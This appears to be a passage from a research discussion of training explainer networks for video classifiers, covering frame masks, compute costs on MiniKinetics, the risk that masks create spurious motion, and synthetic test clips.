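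Identifying which frames matter would require an additional output with one value per frame and a way to hide frames during training. Nearest-frame replacement could hide them, but the choice of which frame to copy is discrete and has no useful gradient. Vasu and colleagues solve this by making a hard choice when they run the classifier and updating the mask with the gradient of a softened choice. The same method should work when training a module.

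Training an explainer for video looks computationally feasible. Suppose training takes eight epochs on 80,000 short clips, the size of one version of the MiniKinetics dataset. In each epoch, every clip needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the classifier, for a total of 1.92 million passes. The factored masks need 500 forward and 500 backward passes per clip, so a trained explainer would use less computation after about 1,900 clips. Vasu and colleagues explained five times as many clips on EPIC-Kitchens-55 alone, which took their own method about 32 hours.

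Encoding could be a greater danger with videos than with photographs, because a mask that changes from frame to frame creates movement of its own. If a sharp window slides across a blurred background, the classifier might predict "pushing something from left to right", even if the window shows only an empty table. An explainer trained on 80,000 clips could learn to produce such masks. Laying the masks over an unrelated clip, as with the balloon mask and the gravel, would help to detect this.

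Synthetic clips in which the relevant evidence is known would make a good test of the frame values. One could generate clips of a coloured shape that moves left or right, and train one classifier to predict the colour and another to predict the direction. Any single frame shows the colour, so highlighting one frame is enough to explain the first classifier. Determining the direction takes at least two frames, so a motion mask that kept only one would be a wrong explanation of the direction classifier.
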